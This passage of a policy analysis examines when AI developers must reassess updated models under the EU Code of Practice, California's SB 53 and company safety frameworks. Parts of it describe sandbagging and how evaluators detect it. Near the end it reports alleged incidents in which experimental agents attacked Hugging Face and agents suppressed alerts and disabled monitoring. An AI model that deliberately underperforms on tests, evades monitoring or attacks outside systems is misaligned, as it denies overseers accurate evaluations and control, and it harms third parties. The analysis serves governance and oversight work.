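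The better reading is therefore that the baseline is the last version that completed the full process, including external evaluation. METR's template has a similar rule, under which reference models must have completed a full assessment under the Code or predate the Code. The developer can still assess the fifth update fully and use it as the next reference, because a full assessment compares the model with the risk tiers, not only with its predecessor.

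The Code doesn't explicitly prohibit a chain, however, and a signatory could try one. The Model Report must explain how scores compare across versions, so the AI Office could detect a chain by asking for each version's score alongside that of the last fully assessed version.

Comparisons between successive versions are still useful for forecasting. METR's earlier template uses comparisons of consecutive model generations this way, because they show whether progress is speeding up. If Alder gains 3 points with every update, its developer can estimate when it will reach the next tier and prepare safeguards before then.

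When a reference model loses its status, the six-month period covers only the work that the label had let the signatory skip. If the reason for the loss also suggests that the newer model's risks are unacceptable, the signatory can't wait and must restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards, as necessary.

### Why a stronger version can score the same

Adding tasks to a test reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the test fails to draw out what the model can do, a problem evaluators call under-elicitation. This can make a changed model look the same as the reference model, or even safer.

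Refusals often lower a model's score without reducing its knowledge, as they did for gpt-oss in biology. If an update trains Alder to decline more questions about viruses, its biology score might fall from 50% to 30% and meet the benchmark condition, even though it knows as much as before. Under the Code, evaluators should check results for refusals that artificially lower the estimate. METR recommends testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. For a fair comparison, the developer needs such a version of both the reference and the update.

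A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which evaluators call sandbagging. In METR's template, the check for this is to fine-tune the model on the tasks and see whether its score jumps.

Differences in scaffolding are harder to handle, because test software improves between assessments. Suppose the developer tested the reference in January and the update in June, after its engineers had written a better scaffold for the hacking exercises. To separate the effects of the update and the scaffold, it has to run both versions in both scaffolds:

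| | January scaffold | June scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 10% | 14% |
| Updated version | 11% | 22% |

The update appears to add 1 point in the January scaffold. It adds 8 in the June scaffold, perhaps because the new version makes better use of stored notes. A reader who compared only the published scores, 10% in January and 22% in June, would attribute all 12 points to the update. GPT-6 Astra's scores in its two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses show that changing the harness can have a large effect.

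The table also shows that the January assessment underestimated the reference version, which scores 14% with the better scaffold. This is a reason to revisit the original justification even if the developer never releases the update. An old score on its own is a poor baseline, so a developer needs to keep the parameters of its reference version and retest it with current methods.

Signatories must also match the skill of the attackers they have in mind. METR's template suggests trying several scaffolds and letting the model work on a task until its performance levels off, or until the computation costs as much as hiring a skilled person to do it. The company also tells its evaluators whether anyone has worked full-time for at least a week to draw out the model's ability on complex tasks. Without that work, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

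The simplest form of the problem is testing a model without the tools that users will have. If the developer adds the command line but tests Alder as a chat assistant again, the scores will show no change. METR's November 2025 revision schedules light tests before the company gives a model new tools, after each phase of post-training, and after each doubling of effective compute (computation adjusted for more efficient methods).

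Some benchmarks are too easy to show a gain. Muse Spark Contemplating scored only 6.4 points higher than Muse Spark on laboratory protocols, but it had half the error rate. At scores above about 95%, many of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions, so a much more capable model could score the same. On such a benchmark, almost any update would score "no higher than the reference". The Code requires benchmarks that are at least state of the art, which arguably excludes any that the reference model has already saturated.

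Very hard benchmarks can also hide a difference between the two versions. If both solve none of 40 tasks, either one's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, and the difference between 0% and 7% would matter to an attacker who can try hundreds of times. Partial credit helps, because an evaluator who records how many attack steps each version completes can see progress before either version finishes an attack.

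### How wide the safety margin should be

A developer can't remove all of these uncertainties, so the Code requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Appendix 2 also requires a "sufficiently wide" margin for the comparison with the reference. The margin has to allow for later improvements, under-elicitation, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, and safeguards that people may circumvent. The Code doesn't specify how wide the margin should be or how to calculate it.

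METR's earlier template suggests expressing margins as proportions where possible, calibrating them against the accuracy of past evaluations, and widening them for more severe risks. Alder's developer could arrive at its 12% limit this way. Its next risk tier begins at a hacking score of 20%. Suppose outside researchers with better scaffolds have typically achieved scores 1.4 times as high as those the developer measured for its earlier models. A model measured at 14.3% could then score 20% with better scaffolds. Subtracting about 2 points for measurement error gives a limit of roughly 12%. The developer would need about 1,100 independent attempts to keep the error that small.

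The calculation requires a record of past errors, which a new company lacks. Past errors may also be a poor guide if scaffolds suddenly improve. METR's earlier template uses expert judgement where numbers aren't available. A figure that a developer can defend is still better than a vague promise of caution, because others can check whether an update has exceeded it.

The 12% limit allows for a faulty test and for chance, but not for gains from further training. If updates raise Alder's measured score to 11.5%, it is still below the limit, but almost any later improvement would take it over. A developer that expects to update its model often should therefore set a lower limit at the start, or plan the next full assessment for when it expects to use up the remaining margin.

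## How developers define the trigger in their frameworks

Alder's 12% limit is useful only if the developer acts when a score exceeds it. Companies commit to such action in their safety frameworks. METR proposed these frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

A framework has to specify which model changes lead to a new assessment and who decides whether such a change has happened. The Code and SB 53 leave much of this to the companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly defined the trigger with words such as "significantly" and "materially".

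### Frameworks for regulators and frameworks of their own

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frameworks. Anthropic has had its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as its voluntary safety policy, since September 2023. In December 2025 it added a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53 and other regulations.

OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the EU Code. According to OpenAI (2026), its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

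A large developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its own frontier AI framework, but a promise in a separate voluntary policy is not obviously part of that framework. California's Attorney General would therefore find it harder to enforce a strict trigger in the Responsible Scaling Policy than the same trigger in the Frontier Compliance Framework.

The companies have a reasonable defence, since a company that expected a fine for every broken promise would probably promise less. Anthropic also wants to keep its voluntary policy focused on its central safety measures. A voluntary policy can still have legal consequences, because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and a false claim to follow the policy might be one. OpenAI's regulatory framework also refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment governance,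 so the Attorney General could argue that the appendix is part of the regulatory framework.

### OpenAI: the Code's test with fewer examples

OpenAI's rule for updating a Model Report closely follows Measure 7.6 of the Code, including the words "materially undermined", but it gives three examples of grounds for an update, while the Code gives five.

| Ground in Measure 7.6 | OpenAI's nearest example |
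|---|---|
| A condition listed in the Model Report has occurred | None |
| Capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially, e.g., through post-training, tools or more inference compute | Capabilities change materially through further post-training |
| People use the model in materially different ways or build it into materially different systems | The model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increases risk |
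| A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one | A serious incident |
| The earlier assessment appears materially inaccurate | None |

These are only examples, and OpenAI still has to follow the whole of Measure 7.6 if it relies on the Code to show compliance. The full Safety and Security Framework it gives the AI Office may also contain more detail than the public summary. But every difference makes OpenAI's list narrower than the Code's. Because new uses count only if they "materially increase risk", OpenAI seems to favour the narrow reading of Measure 7.6, under which a change matters only if it gives reason to doubt the justification. That reading is defensible, but it is harder to see why OpenAI left out tools and inference compute, which the Code mentions by name.

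OpenAI also weakens the six-monthly update. The Code lets a signatory skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI commits to "determine whether to update" the report every six months, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not *materially* changed. Under this wording, Alder's developer could argue that no update is needed after giving Alder a command line, which changes only its affordances, or after further training that made it less honest but no more capable. The Code would require an update in both cases, unless another exception applied.

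For lighter tests, OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run them at appropriate trigger points, which may include:

- the release of an updated model
- a reason to believe that a model's risk profile may have materially changed

The release trigger is clear and potentially strict, because it covers any updated model, however small the update. The risk-profile trigger is nearly circular, since a developer runs a light test largely to find out whether the risk profile has changed. It makes sense if evidence of a change comes from elsewhere, such as user reports or outside research, but it doesn't help a developer that has just finished a training run and has no such evidence yet. Neither trigger requires OpenAI to test anything, because both use the word "may".

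Other parts of OpenAI's framework are more cautious. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because better scaffolding may later reveal more. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Its highest risk tier for cyber offence describes a "tool-augmented model", so testing a model without tools cannot show that it falls below that tier. OpenAI therefore considers tools and scaffolding when it decides how dangerous a model is, but does not include them among its examples of changes that reopen the decision.

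OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) reports that the company has strengthened its approach to safety, security and transparency in line with the EU's rules. The more obvious gap in OpenAI's framework concerns California's SB 53, which requires the framework to describe how the company determines when a model is substantially modified enough to require disclosures. The phrase "substantially modified" does not appear in the framework.

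OpenAI's rule for updating Model Reports is a poor fit for the missing test, even though OpenAI treats the Model Report and California's transparency report as one document. OpenAI limits the rule to models subject to the EU AI Act, and the rule depends on whether the risks are still acceptable, not on how much the model has changed. An update could give Alder new intended uses and new types of output, both of which a transparency report must list, without affecting any catastrophic risk.

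The omission could hurt OpenAI too, because without its own criterion it would have only the statute's undefined wording to rely on when defending each decision not to publish a report.

### Anthropic: a schedule and a comparison

Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. For each model, Anthropic presents capability and alignment tests, describes its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. It may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

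This is stricter than the law in two respects. The Code's six-monthly updates cover only a company's most capable models, and SB 53 doesn't require periodic public reports on released models. However, Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting the Code's standards in each Risk Report, such as an appropriate minimum period for evaluations, so a Risk Report is not necessarily a full assessment in the Code's sense.

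Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of an individual model in two situations:

- **Public release.** Anthropic releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public.
- **Internal use.** Anthropic determines that a model its staff are using could pose significantly greater risks than all of those models. This covers risks from automated research and from high-stakes misalignment, meaning sabotage by an AI system that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive assets. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish.

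Anthropic does not quantify "significantly" and makes the determination itself. For an internal model, the 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, and it sets no deadline for doing so.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the missing number. Suppose Anthropic sold Alder and a smaller model, and further training made the smaller model twice as good at hacking but still weaker than Alder. Anthropic would not need a separate analysis, because it had already analysed a more capable model. This is sensible if both models have the same safeguards. But if the analysis of Alder relied on account monitoring that the smaller model lacks, it is little use for assessing the smaller one.

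In the example of five updates that each raise a score by 3 points, the measured gain would depend on what Anthropic had published. If it had published nothing about the first four, it would have to compare the fifth with the version it originally analysed and would find a gain of 15 points. If it had published a short system card for each update, each version could become part of the baseline, because the policy accepts a system card or another "public artifact" as analysis. Anthropic might then never find a significant gain. This is less worrying than a chain of comparisons under the Code, because the public would at least see an analysis of every step.

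The trigger for public releases depends on capability alone. If fine-tuning made Alder less honest but no more capable, Anthropic would not have to publish a separate analysis, and the change might not become public until the next Risk Report. For internal models, the trigger depends on risk, so worse propensities or a change in how staff use a model can count. At a minimum, Anthropic's Risk Reports will cover any internal model it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A model could therefore come into scope without any change to its parameters when staff stop supervising each step.

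Anthropic promises to publish its analysis, with redactions, which goes beyond SB 53's requirement that companies send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. It also promises either to keep the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes to them, so weakening a safeguard can require an explanation even if the model hasn't changed.

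Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether development and deployment may continue. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", presumably including what "significantly" means. Anthropic must commission an outside review if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. Anthropic will therefore not need an outside opinion for most decisions that an update is not significant, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees Anthropic, can request a review.

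### Anthropic's regulatory framework and its moving tiers

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is a better place to look for a trigger that would apply to Alder's improved hacking than its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyber offence. In the framework, Anthropic sorts models into risk tiers for each of four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

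Anthropic has revised the tiers often. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, reproduces the document's changelog, which shows that Anthropic revised the tiers in all four categories on 2 March 2026. It revised its thresholds for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons on 8 June, and the automated research threshold again on 24 July.

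A company can change the outcome of a test by moving a tier. Alder's limit of 12% came from a tier that begins at 20%. If the developer moved that tier to 30%, the same calculation would give a limit of about 19%, and a score of 14% would no longer require any action. Anthropic says its revisions better reflect its threat models, the specific ways it thinks a model could cause harm. This is a good reason to revise a tier, and the changes may have made the tiers stricter, but the changelog entries don't show whether they did. When the documents were collected for *Silent Revision*, the earlier versions were no longer on the website that had hosted them, so an outsider could see that a threshold had moved but could not compare the old and new wording there.

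Anthropic's public description of its reporting practice is also looser than SB 53. According to its transparency page, Anthropic publishes a system card or an addendum with each new model family, whereas SB 53 can also require a report for a large update within an existing family. Anthropic has proposed a federal law under which developers would update system cards "if models are substantially modified", but its summary of the proposal doesn't define the phrase.

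### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind bases its approach on what a model can do rather than how much it has changed. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels as those at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the February 2025 version requires evaluations of how close models are to these levels. On its website, Google DeepMind describes protocols for detecting, "throughout the model lifecycle", that a model has reached one.

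Measuring a model's distance from a threshold has the advantage of showing how much room is left. If Alder's risk tier begins at 20%, a rise from 2% to 6% triples its score but leaves it far below the tier, while a smaller rise from 17% to 19% brings it close. A rule based only on the size of the change would treat the first rise as more important. But the last test gives the distance for the version tested, not the current one, so a company that uses this approach also needs a schedule for retesting, and it should test more often as the model approaches the threshold.

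Google DeepMind published the current version of its framework, 3.1, in April 2026. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes it as an improvement, partly because it raises the security standard for misuse risks. But it also describes the new governance section as thin and the framework as still dependent on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind therefore decides for itself what a test result means, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

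Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists a Meta framework from July 2025 and an xAI framework from August 2025. By mid-2026, Meta, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published fuller versions of their frameworks, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute concluded that these frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

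Such gaps can undermine a trigger because no score can require action by itself without a threshold, and each team can assume that another will decide if it is unclear who has the authority.

A framework also needs to define what happens after the trigger is met. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (November 2025) found that xAI's safeguards against loss of control did not correspond to the threshold xAI had set for that risk. A company in this position could retest every update on time and still not know how to respond to a bad result.

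### The triggers side by side

The table compares the main triggers at Anthropic and OpenAI with the EU Code's rules on Model Reports.

| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Time, and capability compared with models already analysed in public | Whether the basis for accepting the risk still holds | Whether the basis for accepting the risk still holds |
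| Numbers | Report every 3–6 months; 30 days for a riskier internal model | Decision every 6 months on whether to update | Update every 6 months for the company's most capable models |
| Effective compute | Not used for timing | Not used | Not used; training compute is one suggested trigger point for lighter tests |
| Tools and scaffolding | No separate trigger for public models | Not listed as a trigger, but considered when judging capability | Listed as a ground for an update |
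| Propensities | Can trigger an analysis of an internal model; otherwise wait for the next report | Not listed | Listed as a ground for an update |
| Internal use | Covered for automated research and high-stakes misalignment | Covered in some cases, for risks from evading oversight | Covered, but the updated report may follow the change |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group | The signatory; the AI Office can question the decision |

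### From a fourfold increase to "significantly more capable"

Anthropic used to have a numerical trigger. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company assessed models in three stages: preliminary testing, comprehensive evaluation and a decision about the model's capabilities. A fourfold increase in effective compute was one of the preliminary testing results that led to a comprehensive evaluation.

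That was under version 2.2, from May 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which introduced Risk Reports. The current timing rules do not include a compute multiple.

Anthropic's main explanation for the rewrite concerns competition between developers, not testing schedules. Its previous policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the world could become less safe. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

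Another reason Anthropic gives applies more directly to triggers. It writes that it cannot currently give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety and let developers decide how to make it. It acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment.

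Critics have focused on the loss of commitment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says flexibility is the new policy's fundamental design principle and argues that abandoning the old policy broke promises many people had relied on. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls Anthropic employees describing the earlier policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. These objections concern the whole policy, but they also apply to the fourfold rule. Anyone with the figures could have checked whether a model had passed it, but whether a model is "significantly more capable" is partly a matter of opinion.

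When Anthropic released version 3.1 of its policy in April 2026, it said readers had found unclear language in version 3.0, including in the threshold for automated research. Anthropic added a clearer definition, with a numerical example of what doubling the pace of progress would mean. The policy is now more precise about what counts as a dramatic speed-up in AI research than about when an updated model needs its own analysis.

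### What a number can and cannot do

An example from Anthropic can be used to convert a multiple of effective compute into calendar time. In this example, developers use three times as much compute each year and their methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold a year. If progress then doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, which would previously have taken two years.

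| Rule | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Test after every fourfold increase | Every 7.6 months | Every 3.8 months |
| Test after every doubling, as in METR's template | Every 3.8 months | Every 1.9 months |
| Report every six months | 3-fold growth between reports | 9-fold growth between reports |
| Report every three months | 1.7-fold growth between reports | 3-fold growth between reports |

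At the slower pace, a six-monthly report comes sooner than a fourfold increase, so moving to a calendar did not necessarily mean less frequent scrutiny. At the faster pace, the fourfold rule would require a test about every four months, while a company reporting every six months could let effective compute grow ninefold between reports, because a fixed schedule doesn't adapt to the speed of progress. Anthropic's rule on significantly more capable models is meant to fill this gap, but it depends on the company's judgement. The growth rates are only illustrative, and the comparison is imperfect because the old rule governed when to test and the new one governs when to publish.

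A multiple of effective compute also depends on judgment, because someone has to estimate how much more effective the training methods make the compute. Alder has used 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP so far. Another 8 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 3 × 10^26, only about 1.4 times as much. To count as a fourfold increase in effective compute, the run would also have to use methods that made the total about 2.9 times as effective. Whether the developer needs a comprehensive evaluation therefore depends on the estimate of that factor.

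Tools and scaffolding are even harder to convert into effective compute. A change of harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores with no further training. A developer could estimate how much extra training would have produced the same gain, but the estimate would differ by benchmark. If the developer counted only training, it would find no increase in effective compute.

Judgement can take all of these changes into account, as well as a drop in honesty or a new way of evading safeguards, but the people exercising it usually want to release the model. An employee who believes an update needs a full assessment can win the argument by pointing to a number the company fixed months earlier. If the framework refers only to a material change, a colleague can always reply that the change is not material.

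A company could combine the two by using a number to set the minimum and letting staff use their judgement only to add to it. For example, Alder's developer could promise light tests on the schedule in METR's template and a full assessment whenever a result exceeded the limit in its Model Report. Staff could order a full assessment sooner if something else worried them, but nobody could cancel one that the rule required. The light tests would often find nothing, which is acceptable because they take little work. A fixed multiple is a worse trigger for a full assessment, which takes a month or more, because it would sometimes require one for a model that had barely changed.

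Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and compares the results with performance levels it has chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a new risk tier. If a model reaches one of these levels, OpenAI looks for further evidence, e.g. from expert red-teaming or outside evaluators. Its public framework doesn't give the levels. The AI Office can request them, but a reader in California has to rely on the company's statement that an updated model stayed below them.

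## What developers did when they shipped updates

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with its own system card and a higher risk rating for cyber offence than it had given any earlier model. Within five days, a watchdog group claimed that the release violated California's SB 53, which had been in force for five weeks. The dispute was about what OpenAI's own framework required after the assessment led to a higher risk rating, not about whether the model needed a new assessment.

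### GPT-5.3-Codex: a new card and a higher rating

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex combines the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. It can work on long, complex tasks that involve research and tool use, and users can redirect it while it works.

OpenAI rated the model under its Preparedness Framework in three areas:

- **Biology:** High, as for its other recent models, with the same safeguards.
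- **AI self-improvement:** below High.
- **Cybersecurity:** High, for the first time at any launch.

OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. This matches OpenAI's written practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule that out.

Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the release that OpenAI was responding to the rating with its most extensive set of cybersecurity safeguards so far, including safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities. OpenAI also offered $10 million in API credits to developers working on cyber defence. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. OpenAI expected this to affect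 a very small portion of traffic.

This safeguard makes the new model harder for outsiders to evaluate. A researcher who tests GPT-5.3-Codex through an ordinary account may get some answers from GPT-5.2 and underestimate the new model. The safeguard also relies on OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.2. If someone found a scaffold that made GPT-5.2 much better at hacking, OpenAI would have to reconsider the safeguards of both models.

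OpenAI did not need to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex was a new model or a substantially modified one, because SB 53 requires a transparency report for either. In the EU, a signatory would need to update its Model Report even if the Commission did not regard GPT-5.3-Codex as a new model, since a first High rating for cyber offence is strong evidence that the risk has changed. But the AI Office had no enforcement powers until August, so only California could have penalised a mistake in February.

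### The claim that OpenAI broke its own framework

Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project had objected. The group argued that a High rating for cybersecurity required specific safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. Developers use such safeguards to catch a model that deceives them, hides its abilities or otherwise works against their intentions. The claim falls under SB 53 because the law requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks.

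OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the Preparedness Framework. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report. It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when a High cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

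The dispute is partly legal and partly factual. OpenAI's two legal answers are compatible, because a reader can misunderstand an ambiguous sentence. But the public can read only a framework's wording, not the intent behind it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A judge might not apply that rule to a safety framework, which is not a contract, but OpenAI would struggle to argue that its unclear drafting should count against the public.

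The timing also matters, because OpenAI made the clarification in the safety report for the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not have to do anything more if the clarification only recorded what the framework had always meant. But if it changed the rule, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, and a statement in a model's safety report may not be enough.

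The factual question is whether GPT-5.3-Codex could operate independently for long. OpenAI described it as a model for "long-running tasks", which seems to count against the company but doesn't prove it wrong, because a model can work for hours under a programmer's supervision and still fail when nobody corrects it. A developer that relies on the distinction between supervised and independent work should therefore publish the test it used.

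OpenAI's defence also holds only for the version OpenAI assessed. Suppose Alder's developer leaves out a safeguard because Alder can't work unsupervised for more than an hour. Further training, a better scaffold or a larger compute allowance could each remove that limit. Under the EU Code, the developer should therefore list the limit in the Model Report as a condition its justification depends on, and test whether it still holds after every update that might affect it.

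The dispute returned in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its internal red lines, and recalled the February dispute about the same safeguards. The attack involved later, experimental models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. But it lasted about two and a half days, according to the state of California, so OpenAI could hardly have used its February argument for the models behind it.

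### A new report with the old rating

Meta published a separate safety report for Muse Spark Contemplating, the version of Muse Spark that uses several agents and more inference compute, but kept the old risk rating.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Muse Spark Contemplating |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Coding, reasoning and professional knowledge in one model | Several coordinated agents and more inference compute |
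| What the company published | A system card | A separate safety report |
| Effect on the rating | Cybersecurity rose to High | None |
| Reason given | Precaution, without definitive evidence | No qualitatively new risks |
| Main weakness | Dispute over which safeguards the rating required | Earlier result assumed to hold for cyberattacks |

Meta published an assessment after a change to inference compute, so it would be hard for a competitor to argue that such a change never deserves one. Meta also showed that a company can publish a report without repeating every test, as long as it explains which earlier results it still relies on.

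Both products had new names, and Anthropic's practice of documenting each new model family also depends on names. A new name is a convenient trigger because customers can see it and it requires no measurement, but a company can change a product without renaming it. The published reports can't show how often this happens, because companies usually publish no assessment of updates they consider too small to document.

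For the same reason, these two releases don't establish whether companies generally follow their written criteria. OpenAI followed its practice on uncertain thresholds, but whether it complied on safeguards is still disputed. A regulator would need the company's internal records to check the decisions that led to no report.

### Changes before release

The most serious incidents of 2026 involved model versions that customers could not use. In his November *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that experimental versions of OpenAI's models reached the public internet in July and attacked Hugging Face, with hundreds of agents acting in coordination. He also alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its released models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments.

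Developers have legitimate reasons to test a model without its refusals, since refusals can hide what the model is able to do. But removing a safeguard also changes the risk of the test. If Alder's developer tested a version without refusals on a network with a route to the internet, it would learn little about what could go wrong during the test from its assessment of the released Alder.

California's reporting rules don't cover changes to test versions well. A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it deploys a model, and it usually sends the state summaries of its internal-use assessments only every three months. It can change a test version's tools and safeguards several times in a day.

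### When the AI Office sent its first requests

The European regulators began with requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first ones to 24 August 2026. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, and he writes that the firm saw the AI Office's supervision at first hand. His date is better than Mondaq's 29 August, which is almost certainly wrong because other outlets had already reported the requests by then.

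Two articles published on 26 August support him. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and reports that the Commission used its new powers for the first time that week. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) attributes the news to a Commission spokesman.

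The later date probably comes from the publicity. 29 August was a Saturday, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that Virkkunen posted about the subject on LinkedIn that weekend. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies.

The AI Office called each document a "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, Article 91 of the AI Act requires such a request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and a deadline, and to warn the company about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for failing to respond.

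The AI Office may have concerns about a company even if it has not sent that company a request. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission did not send the safety questions to every provider because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. According to CADE, the AI Office's FAQ describes the same approach, in which the Office starts with technical dialogue and uses its formal powers if dialogue is not enough.

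### What the requests imply about records

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's requests on safety and security covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluating models and reducing systemic risks.

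None of these reported questions is directly about when a provider reassesses a changed model, but a provider can't answer them accurately without knowing which version each answer describes. If external evaluators tested the Alder chat assistant in June and the provider added the command line in September, the statement "external evaluators tested Alder" would be true but misleading.

The records in the table below are an inference from the subjects of the requests, not a list that the AI Office has published.

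| Subject of the request | What the provider would need to have recorded |
|---|---|
| Access for external evaluators | The version they tested, its tools and safeguards, and any later changes |
| Outside safety recommendations | What the provider changed in response, when, and whether it tested the result |
| Monitoring after release | Which version and scaffold each report of misuse concerns |
| Protection against theft | Where copies of the parameters are, including older versions and those without refusals |

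A provider could assemble some of the documentation after receiving a request, but it would have trouble reconstructing why it had decided that an update didn't need a full assessment. It needs a note written at the time that records the version, the light tests it ran, the results, the limit it compared them with and who made the decision. Mondaq similarly advises providers to treat documentation as an ongoing concern and to keep risk assessments and incident records ready for scrutiny.

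Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, wrote to EU leaders in November. They argued that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build its own capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results. Without such checks, the AI Office could read a careful explanation of why an update was minor and be unable to tell whether the scores in it were right.

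### Questions about incidents

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on Friday 6 November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had answered the earlier requests, and the Office was analysing the replies. It now wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and which models had caused them.

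Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This is a more basic problem than a vague trigger for reassessment, because a developer can't decide whether an incident undermines its risk assessment if it hasn't noticed the incident.

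According to Uuk, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. Of the reported questions, this one comes closest to the issue of when a provider must reassess risk. To answer it, a company must compare its assessments from before and after the incident. Other signatories could face the same question about the attack on Hugging Face, because Measure 7.6 of the Code also covers incidents involving another company's similar model.

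The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If a new version of Alder had the same hacking score as the old version but was better at avoiding monitoring, the capability tests would show no change even though the justification in the Model Report no longer held. The concern has some basis. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

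### Whether the EU rules reach a model in testing

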